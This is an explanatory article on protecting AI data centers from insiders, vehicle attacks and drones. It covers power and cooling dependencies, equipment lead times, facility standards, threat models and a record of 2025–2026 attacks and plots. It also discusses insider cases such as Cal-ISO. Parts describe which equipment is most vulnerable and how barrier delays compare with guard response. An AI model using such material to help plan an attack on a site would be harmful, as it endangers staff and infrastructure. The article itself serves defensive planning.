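# Physical security of AI data centers against insider threats, vehicle attacks and drones

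## What an AI data center contains and how sites are protected

Physical security for AI data centers protects the buildings where AI models are trained and run, and the power, cooling and network equipment around them, from deliberate damage and theft. Operators have to plan for insiders (anyone with authorized access to a site, including employees, contractors, guards and vendors), vehicles that attackers use as rams or load with explosives, and drones. Many of the methods come from protecting nuclear plants, embassies and military bases. Iranian strikes hit data centers in the Gulf in 2026, so these methods can now be checked against a wartime case.

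A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of networked computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) distinguishes training centers, which produce models by processing large amounts of data, from inference centers, which run finished models for users. Inference centers can be built near cities, which keeps delays short. Developers are putting new training centers in more remote places, in states such as Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming, to be close to power plants. A remote site has room for a wide perimeter, but police may take a long time to get there.

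### From the substation to the data hall

CENELEC's *prEN 50600-1* (2026), a draft from the European electrotechnical standards body, gives each function of a large data center its own space, from the transformers to the computer room. Electricity arrives at a substation, where transformers lower its voltage for the buildings. If an attacker destroys the main transformers, the campus loses grid power and depends on its backup generators and the fuel stored beside them. Assuming, for illustration, that the generators burn 0.27 liters of diesel per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt load uses 27,000 liters an hour, so how long the site can run without the grid depends on the size of its tanks and whether fuel trucks can reach it. If only the generators are destroyed, users would notice nothing until the grid next fails.

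Generators need time to start and take the load, so batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) power the servers until then. Without the batteries, even a momentary dip in grid power can crash servers. Switchgear, the assembly of large switches and breakers, routes power through the site. Without working switchgear, a hall can lose power even when the grid and generators both work.

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat. Chillers, pumps and cooling towers remove it, and a site that loses them has to shut down its computers. Fiber-optic cables enter the premises and each building at a few points. If someone cuts every route, an inference center can no longer serve users, though a training run with its data on site may continue for a while. Crews can usually splice a cable within hours or days. Staff monitor and operate all of this equipment from control rooms. Losing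 these rooms would leave staff unable to monitor the equipment, and an intruder who took them over could stop power or cooling without touching a server. The data hall holds the racks of servers and AI chips. Damage there destroys the most expensive equipment on the campus and any data that exist nowhere else.

Bruner (2026), in *Protecting the Cloud Starts at the Perimeter*, compares large campuses to self-contained cities and complains that many of their outlying parts, such as utility vaults and exterior cabinets, have had little more protection than a shared PIN code. Bruner works for a lock manufacturer, but much of the power and cooling equipment does stand outside the halls.

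Replacing it is slow because the data center boom has left the factories that supply data centers with little spare capacity. The table gives typical waits between order and delivery. The transformer figure comes from a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reported in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. The other figures are for the Americas and come from *Supply chain* (2026), a review by the construction consultancy Linesight.

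| Equipment | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks on average (US, second quarter of 2025) | Power Magazine |
| Large generators | 100 to 105 weeks | Linesight |
| Switchgear and UPS | Low 30s to 40 weeks for much of the market | Linesight |
| Cooling equipment | About 26 to 40 weeks | Linesight |

Sources disagree about how long buyers wait for a power transformer, but even the shortest estimate is about a year. PwC analysts cited by pv magazine USA (2026) put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. Power Peak Digest reports estimates from the research firm Rystad Energy of more than 24 months for units of 100 megavolt-amperes and above (enough for a load of roughly 100 megawatts), and three to six years in some cases, though waits have largely stopped growing. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told Power Magazine that there is no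 shortage and that a standard substation unit can arrive 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. Tarver earns a margin on such sales, and the magazine found the claim difficult to validate. The US also depends on foreign factories, which Wood Mackenzie expected to supply 80% of its power transformers in 2025.

These numbers are not repair times. An operator that keeps a spare, or can divert a unit on order for its next building, waits only for transport and installation. Other operators must order a replacement and wait behind earlier orders.

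### What sets AI sites apart

AI data centers have transformers and chillers, as ordinary ones do, but they concentrate far more value and power in one place, and their computers depend much more on one another.

The main processors are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which do many calculations in parallel. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a cluster of 100,000 at xAI. If each GPU and its share of the server cost an illustrative $30,000, the hardware would cost about $490 million for Meta's cluster and $3 billion for xAI's. Power demand grows with the number of chips. Lee lists a 144-megawatt AI data center planned for Indonesia, and the largest campuses need several times that.

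AI racks draw so much power that designers are switching from air to liquid cooling, in which pumps send coolant through plates mounted on the chips. Liquid removes more heat, but if the pumps stop, there is little time before the chips overheat. For example, a rack drawing 100 kilowatts would warm 100 liters of standing water by about 14 degrees Celsius a minute.

AI data centers also hold model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model, and Lee adds that thieves can use them to build similar models with fewer resources. Weights that took months and a building full of chips to produce may fit on a few disks.

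A single failed GPU can also halt an entire training job, a fragility few other workloads share. In each step of synchronous training, every GPU processes its portion of the data, and then all of them must combine their gradients, which indicate how to adjust each weight, before any can begin the next step. *MoFa* (2025) reports that Llama 3's training had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. That is only one failure per GPU in nearly six years, but at the same rate a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, reports that fully synchronous training at about this scale made effective use of only 44% of the time. Letting the rest of the cluster continue while one group of GPUs restarts raised the share to 80%.

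Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's state, limit how much work a training job loses when it stops. After a failure, the job goes back to the latest checkpoint and loses only the work done since, as *All is Not Lost* (2025) describes. If saves are *T* minutes apart and failures happen at random, the average loss is *T*/2 plus the time to restart. Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes as an example of a common interval. At that interval, a job on 16,384 GPUs would repeat 15 minutes of work on average, or about 4,100 GPU-hours. More frequent saves reduce the loss, but writing terabytes to remote storage can delay training. ByteDance's system saves at every step with less than 0.9% overhead, and it kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive up to 97% of the time.

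It does so partly by spreading backup copies across other groups of machines in the job. This works well when GPUs break, but a fire or warhead that destroys the whole hall destroys those copies too, so an operator that fears attack also needs a recent checkpoint at another site. However, each extra copy contains the weights and gives a thief another place to steal them from. A checkpoint also saves only the work already done, so the operator still has to find thousands of free chips to resume.

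### Secrecy, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort possible harm into failures of secrecy, integrity and availability. Secrecy fails when someone learns or copies something they should not, such as model weights. Integrity fails when someone alters data, code or hardware, and the system runs but gives wrong results. Availability fails when the system does not run.

A truck bomb threatens availability almost exclusively, as does a one-way attack drone, which carries a warhead and explodes on its target. An insider may target any of the three. The final draft of an international standard on data center security (ISO/IEC, 2023) makes a related distinction between forcible threats and surreptitious attacks, which are meant to go unnoticed.

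Integrity breaches may be the hardest to find. Wan and colleagues explain that one corrupted gradient from a single machine can contaminate the entire model's update. In one case that involved no attacker, ByteDance's engineers needed more than eight hours of offline stress testing to identify GPUs that were silently making errors. Deliberate corruption would presumably be harder to find, because a saboteur would try to hide it.

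### Deter, detect, delay, respond

Physical protection has four functions. Deterrence persuades an attacker not to try. Detection alerts the defender that an attack has begun, delay slows the attacker, and response brings people who can stop the attack. CENELEC states that a barrier should delay an intruder for longer than it takes to stop them, and that the delays of successive barriers add up.

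That sum overstates the protection if an intruder passes any barrier undetected, because delay before the first alarm gives guards no extra time to respond. At an illustrative site, the fence delays an intruder by 30 seconds, the open ground by 90, the building door by 180 and the data hall door by 120, for a total of seven minutes. Guards take five and a half minutes to arrive. If a sensor detects the intruder at the fence, the guards arrive with 90 seconds to spare. If the first alarm comes when the intruder starts on the building door, only five minutes of delay remain and the guards arrive 30 seconds late.

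Insiders, vehicles and drones complicate this calculation in different ways. A technician with a valid badge does not set off an alarm. A heavy truck at speed gives guards only a few seconds to respond, so the barrier has to stop it without their help. A drone flies over fences without slowing down.

Sites usually rely on defense in depth, which means several independent layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not expose the asset. Most of the benefit depends on the layers being independent. If, for example, an intruder has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of three layers, and the layers fail independently, the chance of passing all three is one in a thousand. But suppose all three rely on the same badge database, and in 2% of attempts the intruder has corrupted it and can pass every layer. Each layer would look as strong as before, but the chance of passing all three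 would rise to about 2.1%, some twenty times higher.

The layout of the grounds around the building can help deter and detect intruders. Crime prevention through environmental design means shaping a place so that intruders feel exposed and staff can see them. Planners keep shrubs low and away from the fence, light the ground evenly to avoid dark gaps, and lay out paths and parking so that visitors have one obvious way in and anyone elsewhere stands out. Clear sight lines also let a guard judge from a distance whether a fox or a person set off an alarm.

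### Risk as a product

To decide which security measures to fund, planners often calculate risk as likelihood × vulnerability × consequence. Likelihood is the chance that someone attempts a given attack in a year, vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. With illustrative values of 2%, 50% and $400 million, the expected loss is $4 million a year. A barrier that cut vulnerability to 10% would reduce the expected loss to $0.8 million a year, so it would be worth up to $3.2 million a year.

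The formula is useful for comparing measures but much less reliable as a forecast. Attackers choose their targets, so hardening one building may send them to the one next door, which changes likelihood as well as vulnerability. The likelihood of a rare attack is close to a guess, and any error in it carries through to the result. CENELEC's draft sorts events into bands, from those expected within 10 years to those expected in more than 100, and includes wars, terror and attacks by staff among the risks to consider. These bands suit floods, which have long records, but a war can move a site from the lowest band to the highest in a week.

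Some risk remains whatever security measures are in place. ISO/IEC's final draft lets the owner accept that risk, add further measures, or transfer the risk to someone else, such as an insurer.

### The facility standards

ISO/IEC 22237, the international series of standards for data center facilities, grew out of the European series EN 50600 (TÜV NORD, *EN 50600 Data Center Standard*). Part 6 covers security (ISO/IEC, 2024). Designers use it to assign Protection Classes to individual rooms or zones rather than to the whole site. There are four classes each for unauthorized access, intrusion, fire, and internal events such as overheating or leaks, and three for external events. The European series puts power and cooling rooms in class 3 and bases its intrusion classes on a separate standard for how well doors and windows resist burglars.

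These classes fit AI sites imperfectly. CENELEC defines physical security by its contribution to availability. Its early draft of the European security part, *prEN 50600-2-5* (2014), made class 3 the minimum for computer rooms but said this minimum did not account for the security of the data inside. An operator worried about theft of model weights has to justify higher classes through its own risk analysis or use the security levels SL1 to SL5, which rank the protection of weights by the attacker it should withstand. TÜV NORD's list of external events includes electromagnetic interference, vibration, flooding, gas and dust, but not vehicles or weapons. TÜV NORD, which sells its own evaluation scheme, also warns that certificates are hard to compare because the standard has no official scheme.

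The main American data center standard, TIA-942 from the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), covers security, site location, architecture, power, cooling and fire safety. Its four ratings are Basic, Redundant, Concurrently Maintainable and Fault Tolerant. TIA counts more than 1,000 certifications in over 800 data centers and plans an addendum on AI for mid-2027 that will focus on cabling, cooling and electrical systems (TIA, 2026).

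The ratings mainly measure how well a site withstands breakdowns. A fault-tolerant site keeps running when any one component fails, but an attacker can disable two at once. Cloud companies apply the same logic on a larger scale by grouping data centers into availability zones. Each zone has separate power, cooling and networks, so zones should fail independently, but in the Gulf in 2026 zones failed together.

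## Who might attack, what they want and how often it has happened

Owners have to decide whom they are protecting a site against before they buy equipment, because a fence that stops a copper thief will not stop a drone. Security planners do this with a threat model. They list the kinds of people who might attack, what each kind wants, what tools and skills they could bring, and how close they can already get. Then they trace the likely routes on a plan of the site. An attacker who wants model weights has to reach the data hall, a backup copy or an employee's login, while one who only wants to shut down the campus can attack the power supply instead.

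| Adversary | Usual aim | Means | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves | Copper, tools, chips or servers to resell | Hand tools, a van, a borrowed badge | Mostly outsiders, sometimes contractors or drivers |
| Protesters | Attention; delay or cancellation of a project | Crowds, blockades, occasional trespass | Public roads and meetings |
| Lone attackers | Revenge or a political message | Guns, fire, homemade bombs, vehicles | Public information; a few have worked at the site |
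| Extremist groups | Disruption of a system they oppose | Arson and sabotage, often with some planning | Equipment in unguarded places |
| Criminal organizations | Money from extortion or stolen goods and data | Bribes, false identities, hacking | Insiders they have paid or threatened |
| States | Secrets; in a conflict, damage to a rival | Spies and suppliers; in war, drones and missiles | Insiders recruited over years; in war, none needed |

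Protesters are in the table because a blockade can hold up staff and fuel trucks, but most protesters break no law. Insiders have no row of their own because any other adversary may recruit one, and some insiders act alone. The Counter Extremism Project points out in *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* that employees may have access to a facility and know its weaknesses. It takes this point from *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026), a study of how AI creates grievances that can lead to violence.

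The classes also overlap. An attacker might be a neighbor furious about a planning decision, or a worker who blames automation for a lost job. The Counter Extremism Project warns that counterterrorism agencies could miss such people because they usually look for known organizations, flows of money or a clear ideology.

States have by far the widest range of means. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* suggests that adversaries could target data centers to harm their rivals. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Ukrainian drones took out three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers.

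### The design basis threat

No site can defeat every attacker in the table. A design basis threat is a written description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat, and it sets the limit of the owner's duty. The practice is well established in nuclear security. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires power plants to withstand a vehicle bomb and an assault by well-trained, armed attackers with help from an insider, and it keeps the exact numbers secret. When it revised the rule in 2007, it left out deliberate airliner crashes because it considered active defense against aircraft a job for the military and other federal agencies. Under another rule, plant owners do not have to design against attacks by an enemy of the United States.

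AI companies have more freedom. As of April 2026, US data center owners were largely setting their own physical security requirements, and the Trump administration had given no sign of wanting new ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). An owner's design basis threat for a training campus might include these attackers (all figures are illustrative):

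- three outsiders on foot, with power tools and whatever they can learn about the site from public documents
- one insider with a valid badge for the data hall, who acts alone and wants to copy weights or damage equipment
- a 7-tonne truck that approaches the gate at 50 kilometers an hour
- a small commercial drone with a camera

Each line leads to a requirement that the owner can test. The three outsiders on foot determine how long doors and walls must hold before guards arrive, and how many guards are needed. The truck determines the rating of the barriers. The insider is a reason for two-person integrity, a rule that nobody may be alone in a protected area or perform a critical act alone. If the owner planned for ten outsiders with rifles instead of these three, the site would need a different guard force and probably a different building.

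This example leaves out one-way attack drones, so the owner accepts that such an attack could succeed. That may be reasonable, but the owner should then record in the document who is expected to deal with the threat, and should plan to recover from an attack, for instance by keeping checkpoints at another site. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes data centers as commercial buildings that were never designed for military threats. Brian Levine, a former cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centers can do very little about a bomb from an F-16.

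Owners with sites in several countries need more than one such document. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Guidepost Solutions, 2026) quotes John Bekisz, a vice president of that security consultancy, as saying that few companies are building underground but many are adding protections suited to each location's risks.

### RAND's five security levels

To assess the threat of model weight theft, owners can start with the security levels SL1 to SL5, which the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, defined in 2024. RAND gave rough, order-of-magnitude estimates of the attackers' resources.

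| Level | Operations it should probably stop | Rough resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
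| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company was meeting SL3, which meant that none could be expected to stop a determined insider or crime syndicate. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter security for its model weights, aimed at most non-state attackers, but the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. It is hard to judge from outside how secure AI companies are at the end of 2026, because they have good reasons to keep the details secret and an interest in rating their own security favorably.

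The scale is also of limited use for the rest of physical security because it covers only theft. A campus could protect its model weights from every spy and still lose its electrical transformers to a vehicle attack.

### Attacks and plots in peacetime

Few physical attacks on data centers are known. The trade magazine Mission Critical counts five reported cases of physical sabotage or equipment theft between 2006 and 2016. By comparison, it reports dozens, almost hundreds, of significant data breaches from cyberattacks in the first half of 2023.

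In one of the clearest plots against a working data center, Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old Texan, planned to blow up an Amazon facility in Virginia. He hoped to knock out most of the internet and provoke the government into a response that would turn Americans against it. In January 2021 a member of the public alerted the FBI to his posts on a militia forum, and Pendley later described the plan to an informant. In April an undercover FBI employee gave him fake explosives, and agents arrested him. He pleaded guilty in June, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison in October. His hope of knocking out most of the internet was unrealistic because Amazon spreads its Virginia region over several availability zones, but a real bomb could still have killed the people in the building.

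Saboteurs in Europe have attacked a construction site and power cables, which are easier targets than an operating data center. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes an arson attack in November 2025 on the construction site of an AI campus at an Equinix data center in Meudon, France. An anarchist cell claimed the attack and accused Equinix of complicity in surveillance and war. Construction sites have valuable equipment and many contractors but often don't yet have permanent fences, cameras and locks. In January 2026, arsonists attacked power cables in Berlin and cut off power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network to which Lubrano attributes at least 13 attacks since 2011, said it had acted against the fossil fuel industry and power-hungry AI data centers.

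In April 2026, attackers in the US targeted people's homes. On April 6, someone fired 13 rounds into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilor who had voted for a data center in his district, and left a note that read "No Data Centers." On April 10, prosecutors say, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) reports that the 20-year-old suspect had a manifesto that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed their purported addresses. He had earlier joined a group that wants to pause AI development, which distanced itself from the attack. Prosecutors have charged him with attempted murder.

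Data centers were also among the grievances in a plot against a UFC fight at the White House in June. According to the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), authorities allege that the group planned to explode drones over the crowd and shoot people as they fled. Police learned of the plot when one suspect's mother called them, and five people face charges of conspiracy to commit murder. The suspects' online group complained that data centers were using up communities' water, but also about government corruption and the Epstein files, so calling this a data center plot would be an exaggeration.

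On June 21, a 23-year-old man entered a fenced substation in Mesa, Arizona, and put a homemade bomb on a breaker, according to prosecutors. It exploded, started a fire and burned him severely, and he called 911. The substation supplies a nearby data center, according to Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) and Rossmann's *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (2026). Prosecutors announced in November that a grand jury had indicted the man on five felony charges, and the court has tentatively set his trial for March 2027. He did not work for the utility. Neither the charges nor the news accounts give a motive, and he may have had no interest in the data center.

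On November 18, a shooting threat halted work for an afternoon at a large QTS data center project in Fayetteville, Georgia. Managers evacuated part of the campus, but police found no active threat, according to Focal News' *Fayetteville police probe shooting threat found at QTS data center* (2026).

No attacker in these cases got into a working data hall. Veilleux-Lepage told Newsweek, in the story the Miami Herald carried, that violence moves toward softer targets as executives and corporate campuses add protection. Local officials are especially exposed because their addresses are public and they have no bodyguards. The 2026 cases fit this explanation but are too few to confirm it, and the attackers may simply have targeted whoever angered them. An owner who strengthens a fence should also consider whether the substation and employees' homes need more protection.

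For comparison, *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), by the extremism research group ISD, lists 39 extremist or grievance-based attacks of all kinds in 2025, which killed 50 people, and 35 foiled plots. The Department of Homeland Security counted 163 direct physical attacks on the US power grid in 2022, including vandalism. By these counts, attacks on the grid are far more common than known attacks on data centers.

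### The dispute over "anti-tech extremism"

US agencies had begun to warn of such violence before the Indianapolis shooting. SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) summarizes internal reports that Wired obtained from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centers, where federal, state and local police pool intelligence. New York's counterterrorism bureau feared that widespread use of AI could set off large protests that turn into unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity." A fusion center in western Pennsylvania listed nation-states, criminals and environmental extremists as possible attackers of data centers. Analysts in Northern Virginia said that anti-government extremists had already done some planning for attacks on data centers and other infrastructure.

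Critics say the label is applied to people who have done nothing illegal. In *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) report on an alert they obtained, which a Philadelphia fusion center sent out in December 2025. The center's analysts judged that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking data centers, but acknowledged having no specific information about plans to do so in the area. Their evidence included a post about burning data centers down, a Facebook meme and references to an anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*. They also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk, though the First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer, objected that the center was associating AI skeptics with terrorists.

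The journalist Daniel Boguslaw goes further, arguing from unpublished agency files that the security apparatus manufactures new categories of threat to sustain itself (interview with Hedges, 2026, *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of 'Terrorism'*). The FBI told Wired that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and federal crimes.

Violence followed the Philadelphia alert within months, so the general worry was sound, but the alert would have done little to prevent the violence. The alert concerned buildings in one region, and the attackers in April targeted homes in Indianapolis and San Francisco. The Soufan Center, which warned of online threats in November 2025, likewise found that people most often threatened to sabotage data centers, and that violent comments were a small but growing share of what it surveyed.

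Angry speech is also a poor warning sign because very few of the people who use it plan violence. Suppose 100,000 people post angrily about data centers and ten of them are planning violence. A screening method that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would produce about 5,000 names, and fewer than one in 500 would be actual plotters. Police could not investigate them all properly, and thousands of lawful critics would be under suspicion.

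The Counter Extremism Project suggests looking instead for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and steps toward an attack. Pendley would have fit these criteria because he had chosen a building and was trying to buy explosives, but most protest would not. The investigations into Pendley and the White House plot both began with a tip from someone outside law enforcement, and people may be less willing to come forward if they expect the police to treat ordinary opponents as terrorists. Lubrano, who takes anti-technology violence seriously, also warns that treating peaceful critics like violent ones could push some peaceful critics toward extremism.

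The distinction affects how a data center operator should respond. A rally at the gate calls for a traffic plan and a polite guard, while someone who photographs the same transformer on three nights deserves a closer look, whatever they think of AI. By September 2026, protests and threats were both part of local disputes over data centers. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings.

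### Why the record is hard to read

Some incidents never become public. Bekisz told Network World that intruders had breached data centers and that the cases stayed out of the media because they were exceptional and did no real harm. Operators have little reason to publicize them. Bloomberg Government lists state breach-notification laws and federal securities rules among the duties to disclose, but these mainly cover compromised data and harm to investors, so an intruder who climbs a fence and takes nothing may not trigger either.

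Other incidents are recorded as something else. The first news report on the Mesa explosion, *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say* (Weiss, 2026), said that officers on a welfare check had found an electrocuted person, so a count of bombings based on first reports would have missed it. Lubrano adds that there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks and that existing databases often file such cases under broader labels such as "anarchist" or "right-wing".

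Other accounts overstate the threat. Skopenow (2026), which sells threat-monitoring software, calls data centers some of the "most attacked pieces of infrastructure around the world." The grid figures alone make that hard to believe. An executive at Salute, which provides security staff and technology to data centers, told Bloomberg Government of "an incredible uptick" in inquiries. That may well be true, but inquiries reflect customers' worry rather than the number of attacks, and Salute profits from that worry. Vendors' claims are more credible when they include dates, places and a counting method.

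Any rough estimate of the risk depends heavily on what share of incidents become public. As an illustration, if 5,000 data centers operated throughout the eleven years from 2006 to 2016, five incidents would be one per 11,000 years of operation. A site open for 20 years would then have about a 0.2% chance of an incident. If only one incident in ten became public, the chance would be nearly 2%.

Even an accurate count of incidents would describe sites that already had guards and locks, so a low number could mean that few people try or that most fail. Researchers at the Uptime Institute, which certifies and studies data centers, favor the second explanation. In a passage quoted by Mission Critical, they call a lack of incidents "a sign of success" rather than proof that the threats are not credible. They may be right, but the same argument would justify any amount of spending as long as nothing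 happened. Records of failed attempts and test break-ins would help settle the question, but operators hold most of that evidence and publish little of it.

Large AI campuses are also too new for a record without attacks to reveal much about the risk. Suppose 200 campuses operated for two years, or 400 site-years, without a serious attack. If the true risk were 0.75% per site each year, the chance of seeing no attack in that time would be 0.9925 to the power of 400, or about 5%. The record would therefore rule out only risks above roughly 0.75% at 95% confidence. For a $5 billion campus that an attack would destroy completely, a 0.75% annual risk means an expected loss of $37.5 million a year. The calculation also assumes that the risk is constant, but it changes when a war starts.

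### What operators and practitioners worry about

Because there have been so few incidents, the industry relies heavily on opinion. *The New Front Line* (Kleyman, 2026) reports the results of the yearly survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals. In 2026, 61% of respondents ranked human threats among their top concerns, against 58% for ransomware. Human threats ranked first for the first time in ten years. Of the respondents, 84% had changed their physical security requirements in the previous one to two years, most commonly by improving surveillance, vetting vendors and contractors more strictly, and strengthening perimeters and access controls.

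The 84% is the more informative number because it describes something respondents did. Human threats' three-point lead over ransomware could easily be noise, and the category covers both insiders and outsiders, so the result doesn't show whether vetting or fences would help more. Bloomberg Government also overstated the result, reporting that more than half of respondents had called human threats the biggest risk, when they had only ranked them among the top ones. Kleyman's article also promotes guidance from a company that sells wireless-device detection.

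In Network World's *War in Middle East raises concerns about physical data center security* (2026), Bekisz says insider threats are the issue his firm discusses most with clients. Visitors face strict rules, but employees can often move around freely and could do harm simply by putting a USB stick into a server. Among external threats, his firm looks at vehicle bombs and ramming, including accidental crashes. For drones, he recommends detecting them and calling the emergency services. The article itself describes the chance of a drone attack on a US data center as "extremely low but not impossible".

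This view, published by Network World in March 2026, comes from one consultant whose firm sells advice on all of these threats. Three months later, prosecutors described a domestic plot that involved explosive drones. Its target was a crowd, so the odds of a drone attack on any one data center may still be tiny, but the case weakens the idea that only states would try one.

The threats that come up most often with clients are also not necessarily the ones that could cost the most. At an illustrative site, insiders might cause a $2 million loss once every five years, while a vehicle bomb might have a one-in-5,000 chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss. Each threat would cost an average of $400,000 a year. Over the life of the building, the owner would see several insider cases and almost certainly no bomb, but would need protection against both.

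## Insiders: what legitimate access allows and what limits it

Fences, gates and guards keep unauthorized people out of a site, but insiders are authorized to enter. Because a valid badge sets off no alarm, the first sign of trouble may be an outage in a data hall, or equipment found missing at a stock count months later. Insiders also have more time than intruders to learn which rooms have no cameras, try something small to see whether anyone reacts, and wait for a better opportunity.

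In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) drew lessons for nuclear sites from insider cases in banking, intelligence, the military and other fields. They report that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Insiders could be involved in a smaller share of thefts at data centers, because nuclear sites have unusually strong outer defenses, which may leave insiders as the only practical route. That share will probably rise as data center operators improve their perimeters.

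Some insiders can use their access to check whether they are under investigation. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, did this by searching the bureau's database for his own name.

### What each job makes possible

| Role | Usual access | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall technician | Racks, spare parts, failed drives | Theft of chips or drives, planted devices, damage to servers |
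| Electrician or cooling engineer | Switchgear, batteries, pumps, control panels | Loss of power or cooling, damage to equipment that takes months to replace |
| Cleaner | Many rooms, often outside office hours | Theft of small items, planted devices, reports on routines |
| Guard | Keys, cameras, alarms, patrol schedules | Letting outsiders in, ignoring alarms, theft |
| Delivery driver | Loading dock, shipping documents | Theft or substitution of goods, tips about arrivals |
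| Construction worker | Walls, ducts and cable routes before anyone closes them | Hidden devices or defects, copies of plans |

A saboteur needs only a moment beside the right equipment, but a thief also has to get something out of the building, which gives the operator another chance to notice the theft at the exit. Encrypting storage makes stealing model weights harder still, because a stolen drive is useless without the key, so nobody should have both a badge for the racks and a login that can decrypt the weights.

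Guards belong in the table because, in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, they committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. That figure doesn't show how likely any one guard is to steal, but it does mean that a site that hires more guards also adds insiders who have better access than most.

Planted devices are a particular worry because they keep working after the insider leaves. Tom's Hardware's *Engineer used 360-degree cam hidden in bag of snacks* describes an engineer who used a hidden camera to try to steal memory-chip manufacturing technology for China. The IT security team identified the engineer through the camera's wireless signals. Radio detection works only on devices that transmit, so operators also need people to inspect rooms and equipment. At a construction site, they must inspect before workers close the walls.

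### Malice, coercion and carelessness

Malicious insiders want to do harm or enrich themselves, but many had no such plan when they were hired. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee of a Russian facility for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992.

Attackers can coerce insiders into helping them. In 2004, robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The vault opened only if two managers worked together, but the robbers kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both men to help. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part willingly, and he was acquitted. Even afterwards, investigators could not easily tell a victim from an accomplice. Fair pay and good management may keep an employee from turning malicious, but they can't help one whose family has been kidnapped. An operator can give staff a discreet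 way to signal duress, and can require approval from someone at another site for the most dangerous actions.

Careless insiders mean no harm, but they hold a door for a stranger or prop one open on a hot day. Roger Johnston, a security researcher whom Bunn and Sagan quote, considers careless and complacent employees a greater threat than malicious ones, partly because they unintentionally help outsiders.

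A few people fit none of these types well. Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control system of the Ignalina nuclear plant to show that it needed better security, and hoped for a reward. A check for criminal contacts or foreign loyalties would not have flagged him.

### A power switch in California and an oil valve in Belgium

On the night of Sunday, April 15, 2007, Lonnie Denison, a contract system administrator in a dispute at work, cut the power in a data center of the California Independent System Operator (Cal-ISO), which manages most of the state's electricity grid. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Alleged saboteur of power grid gained access despite warning*, his employer had told Cal-ISO days earlier to keep him out, but Cal-ISO had removed only some of his access. That evening he tried to log in to the computer network and failed. Later, card readers and a handprint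 scanner let him into the building and then into an inner computer room, where he broke a glass cover and pressed the emergency power-off button.

The computers that communicated with the electricity market crashed. An IDG News report, reprinted in Control Global's *From Brian Mast...a clear non-cyber power attack on Cal-ISO* (2007), says that the data center was down for about two hours, that 20 technicians needed about seven hours to restore everything, and that the cost was $14,000. The next day Denison emailed a bomb threat. California ISO (2007) says that it evacuated about 500 employees and moved control of the grid to a second center within minutes. The FBI arrested Denison two days later, and he pleaded guilty in December, as UPI's *Man attempted to shut down power grid* (2007) reported.

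No customer lost power, but accounts differ on how dangerous the shutdown was. The FBI believed it could have disrupted the grid across the western United States if it had happened at a time of peak demand. Cal-ISO replied that no single action could affect the grid and that the computers supporting grid operations had kept running.

The locks and hand scanner at Cal-ISO worked correctly, but they admitted Denison because the list of authorized people was out of date. Prosecutors said that shortly before he pressed the button, he had discovered that his computer privileges were gone, so removing only part of his access may have been worse than removing none.

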